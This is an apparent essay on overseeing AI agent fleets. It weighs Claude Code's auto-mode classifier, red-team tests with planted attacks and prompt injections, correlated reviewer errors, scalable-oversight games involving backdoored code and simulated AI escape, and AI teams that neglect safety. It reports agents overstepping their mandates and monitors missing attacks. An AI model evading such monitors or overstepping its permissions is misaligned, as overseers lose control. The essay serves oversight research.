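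Better communication lowers h. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) argue in their survey *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that this lets experts help more people, so the workers below them need to know less. But a principal who gets excellent case summaries would be making a mistake by hiring less knowledgeable reviewers if those reviewers failed to recognize difficult cases. A worker who can't repair a machine knows to ask for help, but a reviewer who overlooks a split payment thinks the renewal is routine and doesn't escalate it. The 29% of faults that reviewers miss are therefore never passed up as exceptions.

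### How auto mode reviews actions

An AI reviewer could avoid much of this payroll. The best-documented example in use is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic explains in an engineering post. It approves single actions but doesn't renew mandates.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control, also go ahead unchecked. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If that answer is to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

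In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full procedure blocked 0.4%. But the second look also raised the miss rate for actions in which an agent had overstepped, from about 7% to the 17% mentioned earlier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. A separate check scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent.

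When an agent delegates work to a helper, the agent's instructions appear where a user's normally would, so everything the helper does can look authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the agent hands it over, and checks the helper's actions before it returns its results. A chain of AI reviewers would need the same protection, or a reviewer could mistake another agent's instructions for the principal's.

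Some prohibitions are fixed. According to Anthropic's August announcement, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own prohibitions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without a user, the process ends instead.

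This is management by exception, and the threshold seems well chosen. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, twenty wrong blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions. If a session reaches the threshold sooner, either the agent is probably misbehaving or the classifier is probably wrong about the user's systems. But the decision then goes to a person, and people approve nearly every prompt they see. A warning that the classifier has blocked three actions in a row might make them more careful, though Anthropic reports no test of this.

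### What happened in use

Anthropic tested the classifier for weaknesses by having Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks. Anthropic then gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%.

The 7% miss rate includes attacks that Apollo had already shown to Anthropic, so some of the gain could have come from tuning the classifier to those examples. On a second set that Apollo had kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have ended just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The attacks were more malicious than anything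 an agent would normally try, so these miss rates don't apply to everyday use.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions, described earlier, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for milder reasons, the auto mode figure would look better even if the classifier prevented nothing. The comparison is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference auto mode caused.

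A test of planted instructions gives clearer evidence for automated review, though mostly from a competitor's product. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 6% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

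### Why approving actions isn't renewing mandates

None of these results shows that an AI can judge whether a mandate should continue. The classifier takes the user's request as given and checks whether an action fits it, whereas a reviewer at renewal must decide whether the request itself should still stand. A supplier agent's goal could be outdated even if every payment it makes fits its mandate.

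In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If a model has trouble inferring what someone wanted a few minutes ago, it may have more trouble inferring whether they still want something they asked for last quarter.

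Developers can also test action approval more easily than mandate renewal, because they can collect dangerous commands and count how many the classifier blocks. Nobody has a comparable collection of mandates that people should have ended.

An AI reviewer could still do part of the job. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch. Comparing an agent's powers with its purpose is a normal part of renewal, as is searching three months of bank records for split payments. A model can do both for every agent without getting tired, but someone else has to tell it when the firm's plans have changed.

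### Errors that AI reviewers share

Additional AI reviewers correct fewer of the first reviewer's mistakes than a principal might expect, because models tend to make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. This suggests that better models won't automatically solve the problem of correlated errors.

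Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from extra members. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

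These studies used majority votes, and a principal can choose a different rule. If any reviewer may stop a renewal, a faulty mandate continues only when all of them miss the fault. For two reviewers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply this formula to pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They read the judgements from the models' internal activity as well as their written answers. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

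The running example shows why the families matter so little. One reviewer misses 29% of faults. Two such reviewers would both miss 16% of faults if their misses had a correlation of 0.36, and 14% if the correlation were 0.26. Reducing each reviewer's miss rate to 20% would help more, because both would then miss only 10% even at the higher correlation. A second reviewer is therefore worth having, but a principal should choose it mainly for its accuracy. If either reviewer can refuse a mandate, the two will also stop more sound mandates than one would.

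Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. A principal could similarly ask an AI reviewer, in separate conversations, whether a mandate should continue and whether it should end. If the reviewer said yes to both, its judgement would be unreliable. A reviewer that is consistently wrong would still pass this check.

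A model may also be too lenient when it reviews its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as changing code and forwarding confidential emails. They presented the same action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of planted instructions. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation.

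A principal should therefore never ask the supplier agent, at the end of its own log, whether to renew its authorization for another quarter. Giving the records to a model in a fresh conversation removes most of this bias with almost no extra effort. If it is the same model, it may still miss the same problems as the agent.

### Who reviews the reviewers?

An AI reviewer acts on the principal's authority, so somebody has to renew its mandate too. Adding another AI to check the first doesn't solve this, because somebody would also have to renew the second AI's mandate.

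Checking one reviewer takes much less time than checking 1,000 agents. The principal can repeat a few of its reviews each week, or give it seeded faults, which are known problems placed among real cases. If the reviewer finds all 50 seeded faults, the principal can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of faults like them. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody thought to include. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on prepared examples can overstate how reliably a model judges its own most recent actions.

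Using one AI reviewer for the whole fleet also concentrates the risk. Fifty human reviewers will probably overlook somewhat different things, but a single model has the same blind spots on all 1,000 mandates. If the vendor replaces the model, the principal needs to test the new one before relying on its renewals.

### Weaker overseers and stronger agents

An agent may also be more capable than its reviewer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model tries to evade or mislead another. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten times for each loss. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

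| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

All four results are poor. Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

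The estimates already account for a series of overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and four steps that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that more steps helped in games where overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. When the opponent had the advantage at equal ability, a single step was best.

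These numbers don't carry over directly to renewals. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, whereas an agent with an outdated goal isn't trying to beat anyone. The models date from early 2025 or before, the hidden functions were often obvious to humans, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. A principal can also choose a reviewer as capable as the agent and give it records the agent can't edit.

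Weaker models can do useful checking when the task suits them. The auto mode classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model than the Opus models of the time. It only compared the agent's actions with the user's requests and never saw the agent's arguments, so it didn't have to out-argue the agent. But the results from the games are a reason not to rely on a weaker reviewer alone when an agent actively hides a fault.

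### When nobody in a team feels responsible

A principal might also divide the reviewing among a team of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent running on the same model. They studied teams that build software and write consulting proposals, not teams that renew mandates.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. A single agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager divided it among eight programmers.

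With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two Opus models and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On another task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A principal therefore can't predict how safely a team of copies of a model will act from how the model behaves on its own or from results on one kind of task.

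Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and were less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed sick patients. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The researchers didn't assign these behaviors at random, so the figure doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

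Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer they were personally responsible, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points of each task's safety score.

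| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead alone | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written requirements alone | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead's effect on the news task is small enough to be due to chance. Agents rarely noticed any harm in that task, and a lead can't fix harm that goes unnoticed. All the teams used Claude models, so teams built from other models may behave differently.

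The sepsis result suggests giving one reviewer in a team of AI reviewers responsibility for the whole fleet and the power to stop any agent. Otherwise, each reviewer might correctly approve its own twenty mandates while nobody notices that five purchasing agents are ordering the same parts. The failure of mandatory reporting is also consistent with what happened in the human hierarchy at the start of this section, where problems got lost because the people who saw them could only pass them on.

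### What the principal still has to decide

The principal has to decide whether each goal is still worth pursuing, because the answer depends on what the principal wants. Reviewers can prepare that decision, and a well-written mandate can make it easier. If the supplier agent's mandate ends when orders from its suppliers fall by half, any reviewer can check whether they have. Someone still has to choose the condition and notice when the firm's plans change in a way the condition doesn't cover.

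Requests for wider powers should also reach the principal, because wrongly letting an agent make larger payments may cause an irreversible loss, rather than the delay caused by wrongly stopping it. No reviewer should be able to grant the most dangerous powers, and auto mode's fixed prohibitions are a model for this. The principal must also renew the reviewers' mandates and decide how many missed faults are acceptable.

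This can fit into 10 hours a week if the agents have enough in common. Suppose the 1,000 agents do 39 kinds of work. Reviewing each kind once a quarter takes three half-hour decisions a week. Spending an hour each quarter on each of the 50 most powerful agents adds about 4 hours a week. That leaves about 4.5 hours, enough for nine half-hour cases, which have to cover requests for wider powers, appeals against refusals and checks on the reviewers.

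## At what ratio does re-authorization become a formality?

A principal could follow that schedule every week and still sign each renewal without learning anything about the agent. Renewal is a formality unless the principal would probably notice when a mandate should end, and would then end it.

An owner passes the test if their review would have caught a bad mandate, even if there was none to catch. An owner whose twenty agents are all sound can therefore renew all twenty and pass. An owner who signs the same twenty forms without reading them fails, because they would have renewed a bad mandate too.

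A reviewer may notice that the supplier agent's goal is out of date and still renew its mandate, because ending it would leave bills unpaid or because a colleague depends on the agent. If a reviewer finds 71% of faulty mandates and ends 80% of those, about 57% of all faulty mandates end.

"Probably" has to mean a chance of more than half. The principal should want a much better chance than that for an agent that could empty the firm's bank account.

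### The ratio in the running example

The reviewer with 600 minutes a week, who renews every mandate weekly and gives each the same time, gets these results:

| Agents | Minutes per renewal | Chance of finding an existing fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 94% |
| 20 | 30 | 71% |
| 31 | about 19 | about 50% |
| 40 | 15 | 39% |
| 100 | 6 | 5% |
| 120 or more | 5 or less | 0% |

With more than 31 agents, the reviewer renews more faulty mandates than they catch. If they also end only four-fifths of the faulty mandates they find, the limit drops to 24.

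A reviewer who misses a fault one week may catch it the next. With 100 agents, the reviewer would have a 48% chance of finding it over thirteen weekly reviews, if each review were independent of the others. But a reviewer who missed a split payment because they didn't know what one looks like will probably miss it in all thirteen reviews.

### What moves the ratio

The figure of 31 comes from an invented curve, so it isn't suitable as a limit. The table shows how much the figure changes when one assumption changes at a time.

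| Change to the example | Most agents at a 50% chance | Most agents at a 71% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Clearer records let the reviewer find faults twice as fast | 50 | 34 |
| Good notes cut the opening 5 minutes to 2 | 37 | 22 |
| Renewal every four weeks, with no more to read | 127 | 80 |
| Renewal every four weeks, with four times as much to read | 39 | 22 |
| Events take 200 of the 600 minutes | 21 | 13 |
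| A fifth of faults leave no trace in the record | 24 | 12 |

Renewing monthly instead of weekly gives the largest gain, but only if a month's record takes no longer to judge than a week's. It also means that a fault appearing at a random moment goes two weeks on average before the next renewal, instead of half a week.

Narrowing a mandate helps if it removes powers. An agent that can pay only three named suppliers gives the reviewer less to check, which has much the same effect as a clearer record. Splitting the same work between two agents doesn't help. In the example, the reviewer needs about 19 minutes for a 50% chance of finding a fault under one broad mandate. If the work is split and each half takes half as long to inspect, the reviewer needs about 12 minutes for each half, or 24 in all, because they have to recall two mandates instead of one.

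If half of all faults don't show up in the record, no ratio passes the test, not even one agent per reviewer. Outdated goals are the most likely faults of this kind.

The same reviewer, with the same detection curve, can therefore handle from 21 to 127 agents at the same 50% standard. Real fleets differ in all these respects at once, so the ratio has to be based on the work the agents do. A ratio that suits fifty identical payment agents would be reckless for fifty research agents.

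### Institutions that signed faster than anyone could read

Police in Utah who want to search a home or a phone usually apply through an electronic system. An officer files a sworn statement, and the judge on call opens it and decides whether to issue a warrant. The system records when each step happens. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records to study 33,465 applications that about 120 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020.

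The median review by a judge took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and a tenth took less than a minute. These times are upper limits because they run from when the judge opened the file to the decision, including any interruptions. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew.

De Figueiredo and colleagues compared these times with the length of the approved applications. They conclude that judges skimmed or didn't fully read at least half of them. The result largely held when they excluded routine requests for drunk drivers' blood, standard wording, near-duplicates and resubmissions. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application with about 2,700 words arguing for a night-time search without knocking, which works out at about 3,500 words a minute.

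The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications, and then 40 of those that judges had approved within a minute. Most of the 231 seemed justified, though several had thin or overly broad grounds. One warrant, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case but didn't say whose phone it was.

The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication. It put the average review time at about 12 minutes.

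An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three because a few files that stay open for hours raise the average. When the researchers removed the 17 most extreme cases, the study's average fell to about 9 minutes. The same pattern appeared in earlier figures in The Salt Lake Tribune (2018), where judges took about eight minutes on average but approved nearly 60% of the warrants in less than three. A judge told the newspaper that "nobody wants to be a rubber stamp." The median is more useful to a principal, because a long review of one file doesn't make up for one-minute reviews of others.

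Caseload doesn't fully explain the speed. The district that includes Salt Lake City had the most applications, about 15 a day, typically with one judge on call. At 12 minutes each, they would have taken three hours, on top of the judge's work on arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, some of it at night. But de Figueiredo and colleagues also cite a 1985 study, done long before the electronic system, in which Richard Van Duizend and others watched 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds. A low ratio of cases to reviewers evidently doesn't guarantee a careful review.

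A judge reviewing a warrant application, like a principal renewing an agent's mandate, reads a record written by the applicant, hears no opposing argument, and usually approves. But a warrant permits one search, so the judge doesn't have to assess months of earlier work. Three minutes of review may therefore achieve more for a warrant than for a mandate.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of tests that Cigna accepted for it and marked the mismatches for denial. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. The reporters relied on internal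 documents and interviews with former employees.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. That would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed, but more than 6,000 hours at the Utah median of three minutes per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said its doctors did not reject claims without examining them. It said the system was a way to pay for routine screenings faster, and that nobody went without care because the reviews came after treatment. According to The Hospitalist, members of Cigna's health plans later sued, alleging that the company breaks California's rules on how insurers must review claims.

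If the former employees are right, the denials were effectively decided when someone added a test to the list. Cigna estimated beforehand that adding one nerve test would produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million. A principal who renews fifty agents under one rule is in a similar position. The rule may be sound, but signing fifty renewals adds no further check on it. A real review has to examine the rule and some of the cases decided under it.

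A review that has become a formality can favor denial as well as approval. The Utah judges mostly granted what the officer asked for, while the Cigna doctors confirmed the denials that the software proposed. The Cigna case also weakens the assumption that people quickly notice a wrong refusal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did, a physician, waited seven months before an outside reviewer found that his $350 blood test had been necessary. A principal who lets reviewers stop agents therefore needs an appeal process that takes little effort.

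### Employees' access to computer systems

The access reviews described earlier come closest to renewing mandates. A manager has to decide whether an employee should keep powers that may have made sense when the firm granted them.

Suppose a manager has 12 employees with 40 access rights each. That makes 480 decisions, or 80 minutes of work at ten seconds each. Removing a right that somebody needs brings a complaint the next morning, while leaving an unnecessary one usually brings none, so the easiest way to finish is to approve the whole list.

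Microsoft's complaint about rubber-stamping fits this reasoning, though it is weaker evidence than Utah's timestamps.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Utah's 98% approval rate, like the 97% rate for permission prompts, doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the applications may have deserved approval. Police officers learn what judges accept and have little reason to file hopeless requests. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true baseline for how many applications should have passed or how long a review should take. They also reject the idea that the judges were merely rubber-stamping applications, because the judges refused some.

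A lower approval rate wouldn't prove that a reviewer was careful either. Suppose 5 of 100 mandates are faulty. A reviewer who finds and ends four of the faulty ones has the same 96% approval rate as one who ends four mandates at random, who would usually miss all five.

As a starting point, the Dutch data protection authority suggests that organizations monitor how often a human assessor rejects an algorithm's result, PPC Land reports. This rate is useful as a warning sign. If a reviewer hasn't refused anything in two years, someone should find out why. But a target for refusals would encourage reviewers to refuse requests at random.

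Comparing reviewers who get similar cases is more informative. In some Utah districts, one judge approved nearly every application while a colleague approved fewer than 80%. If the applications were alike, at least one judge was often wrong, although the rates can't show which. But the applications may have differed, since several officers told the researchers they sometimes held an application until a more favorable judge came on duty.

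### Measures that show more

The most direct measure of whether re-authorization has become a formality is the share of planted faults the reviewer catches. Anthropic measured this for action approvals by planting commands. The principal can find their own ratio by planting faults and adding agents in steps until the reviewer catches fewer than half of them.

Comparing the time spent on each case with the shortest possible reading time can show that a reviewer skipped material, without any planted faults. De Figueiredo and colleagues used reading speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute, while an average adult reads nonfiction at 238. If the reviewer must read 3,000 words in the supplier agent's file, that takes more than four and a half minutes even at 650 words a minute, so a reviewer who renews after two minutes hasn't read them all.

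The comparison depends on which words the reviewer has to read. The non-routine warrants that judges approved within a minute had a median length of 1,008 words and a median review time of 43 seconds, which works out to about 1,400 words a minute. But the facts of the case took up a median of only 438 words, so a judge who read nothing else would have needed to read about 610 words a minute, which is skimming speed but not impossible.

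A long review time doesn't prove that anyone read the file, because the reviewer may have left it open and walked away. De Figueiredo and colleagues reject a compulsory wait before approval because it would spoil review time as a measure without making anyone read. Review times should also come from logs, because reviewers estimate their own speed poorly. Judges who heard about the study were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

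A third measure is whether refusals depend on the evidence. Two reviewers can judge the same twenty files separately, or one reviewer can judge two versions of a file, one with split payments and one without. If the reviewer's answer doesn't depend on the payments, the reviewer isn't checking them.

Utah's records provide only indirect evidence on this point. The state agencies didn't keep the text of refused applications, so the researchers couldn't check whether those applications were weaker than the approved ones. A principal who wants to use this measure has to keep the files of ended mandates.

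Among the approved warrants, application length barely correlated with review time (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). That figure probably understates the judges' attention, because files left open for hours can hide a real relationship. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the judge's background and other factors, an extra 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review.

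Judges took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds to deny an application and 2 minutes and 50 seconds to approve one. Denials should be quicker, because a judge can deny an application as soon as one required element is missing but has to check every element before approving it. The opposite result suggests that judges expected to approve and slowed down only when something looked wrong. Some of the extra time may have gone into writing the reason that the system requires for a denial.

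The fourth measure is whether reviewers can later explain a decision. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) describes a proposal to make Utah judges state in writing why they approved each warrant. If reviewers had to do the same for renewals, they could soon start using standard phrases, or a language model could write the statements for them. Twenty statements at three minutes each would also take an hour of the weekly attention budget.

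Answers to a surprise question would be harder to fake. The day after the renewals, someone would pick one at random and ask the reviewer to say, without looking at the file, what the agent is for, what had changed since the previous review, and what would have led them to end the mandate. One poor answer means little, since the reviewer may have read the detail and forgotten it. But a reviewer who regularly can't say what the agents do is unlikely to be judging whether they should continue.

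### The drawbacks of seeded faults

Measuring a single reviewer's detection rate with seeded faults is slow. Including one seeded fault among twenty weekly renewals takes up half an hour of review time, so the reviewer can handle 19 real agents instead of 20. If the reviewer finds 14 of 20 seeds after 20 weeks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 46% to 88%. Narrowing that to ten points either way would take about 80 seeds, or a year and a half. A team of fifty reviewers could collect that many in two weeks, but the results would only measure the detection rate of the team as a whole.

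Some faults are also hard to plant. A tester can easily add a split payment to a copy of a log, but an outdated goal arises from a change in the firm. To plant one, the tester would have to invent an agent that works for a project the firm has actually dropped, and a reviewer who knows the whole fleet might notice that the agent is fake before noticing that its goal is outdated.

Seeding faults also changes the behavior it measures, because it makes faults more common. In the earlier calculation of the reviewer's threshold, seeds that raised the share of faulty cases from 1% to 6% would lower the share of faults missed from 90% to about 65%. This helps while the seeding continues, but a principal who tests reviewers for a month and then stops will overestimate how many faults they find afterwards.

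Planted faults can also do damage. A reviewer who believes one may accuse a real supplier of fraud, so whoever planted it has to reveal it as soon as the reviewer decides. The tester should alter a copy of the file and leave the agent alone, so that a reviewer who approves the planted fault doesn't give a live agent dangerous powers. After enough planted faults, a reviewer may also mistake a real fault for a test and treat it less urgently. Every fault should therefore get the full response until somebody confirms that it was planted.

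A principal who reviews alone can't be surprised by faults they planted themselves, so a colleague or a separate piece of software has to plant them. Employees may also resent secret tests, particularly if the results affect their pay. Telling them that there are planted faults, but not where, is fairer and keeps most of the test's value.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal standard for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the act's text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation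 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union set its starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes software that screens job applicants. A small manufacturer's supplier agent would probably be covered by neither annex.

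The article doesn't limit how many cases one person can handle. Its closest thing to a staffing rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Except in some police and border uses, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which doubles the work per case.

A court could still find that a caseload makes effective oversight impossible. Nobody with 36 seconds per agent could "duly monitor", in the article's words, 1,000 of them. But the principal would have to work out how many agents are acceptable, and could learn only afterwards whether a regulator agreed. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do while giving little attention to whether they realistically can.

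Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the authority published guidance in July 2025 on when human intervention is meaningful. PrivacyWeb reports that intervention must not be merely symbolic and that time pressure on the employee can affect the decision, so caseload matters under this guidance, at least indirectly.

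The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a similar approach. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), as summarized by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), calls for reviewers to have the relevant information, the expertise to use it, and the authority to override the system without fear of repercussions. The last condition matches the second half of the test for renewals, since a reviewer who fears the consequences of ending a mandate may notice the fault and renew anyway. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter forms where it is low.

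None of these conditions sets a number of cases per person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load per reviewer, but this recommendation is not legally binding.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an early version of its guidance, warns that attention to the details of human intervention can hide a larger problem, that the decision itself is unethical or that nobody should be using an algorithm for it. A reviewer renewing an agent's authorization could miss the same kind of problem by checking only whether the agent kept within its mandate.

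Renewing an agent's authorization doesn't replace the human intervention that data protection law requires in individual cases. If an agent refuses loans, a person who reviews it carefully each quarter can decide whether it should continue, but an applicant it wrongly refused in the first week needs a person to look at that refusal.

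## What should happen when more renewals fall due than anyone can review?

Suppose 30 mandates expire this week, and the reviewer with 600 minutes has time for 20 half-hour reviews. The other ten agents will either keep working or stop, even if nobody has chosen a rule, because their software does one or the other when the date passes. The principal can choose among four rules:

| Rule for unreviewed mandates | Who bears the cost of the overload | Habit it encourages |
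|---|---|---|
| Continue by default | Anyone a faulty agent harms, usually later | Putting reviews off, because nothing happens on the expiry date |
| Lapse by default | People who depend on the agents, at once | Renewing without reading, to keep agents running |
| Shrink to safe powers until reviewed | People who depend on the agents, through slower or partial service | Writing generous "safe" powers into mandates |
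| Wait in a queue while low-priority agents pause | People whose agents rank low | Calling every agent important |

Letting a mandate lapse is worthwhile if the harm this prevents exceeds the value of the lost work. Let p be the chance that the mandate is faulty, D the damage a fault would do before the next review, and I the value of the work lost in the meantime. The agent should stop if

p × D > I

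Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fault and does work worth $200 a week (all dollar figures for agents here are illustrative). When its review is a week late, it should stop if a fault could do more than $20,000 of damage in that week. By this test, a newsletter agent can usually continue, but an agent that can empty the firm's bank account should stop.

Restricting an agent's powers can be better than either letting it continue unchanged or stopping it. Suppose the supplier agent could do $50,000 of damage in the week. Letting it continue has an expected cost of $500, and stopping it costs $200. If it could pay only long-standing suppliers, and no more than $2,000 in all, it might still do 70% of its work. The expected cost would then be $80, made up of $60 in lost work and $20 in expected damage.

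The mandate must define the safe powers from the start, because an overloaded reviewer won't have time to define them later. The rule should also remove powers outright rather than require approval for each use. An agent that may prepare payments but must ask before sending each one would add permission prompts to the reviewer's backlog.

A queue can also end an agent's work without anyone deciding to. If 30 renewals fall due every week and the same ten agents always rank too low to be reviewed, those ten never run again. The principal should set a limit, perhaps a month, after which a paused agent gets a review or its mandate ends.

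Stopping an agent can also reveal that its goal is outdated. If the supplier agent pauses for two weeks and nobody asks where the payments are, the firm may no longer need it. This test doesn't work for an agent that watches for fraud or makes backups, because people miss that work only when something has gone wrong.

When an agent's mandate lapses, everything the agent started also has to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes helper agents that keep running unseen after their supervising agent has stopped. It recommends passing the shutdown on to the helpers and giving every agent a time limit, so that an orphaned helper eventually stops by itself.

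### How a deadline produces unread renewals

Lapse by default can lead to mass approval on the last day, even though it looks like the strictest rule. Suppose a principal has 260 quarterly mandates that all expire on 31 March. At twenty half-hour reviews a week, reviewing them all takes the whole quarter. If urgent events take up six of those weeks, 120 mandates are left on the final day. If the principal spends two hours on them, each gets one minute, and in the running example a reviewer finds nothing in the first 5 minutes.

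The principal could let all 120 mandates lapse and review them at twenty a week. The agents would then be idle for three weeks on average, at a total cost of $72,000. If each mandate has a 1% chance of a fault that would do $10,000 of damage over the next quarter, renewing all of them unread has an expected cost of $12,000, so by this arithmetic a principal who clicks "renew all" isn't being careless.

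The arithmetic changes if ten of the 120 agents could each do $1 million of damage. Renewing those ten unread has an expected cost of $100,000, while stopping them for a few days until the reviewer reaches them costs at most $2,000. The principal should therefore let the ten lapse and review them first.

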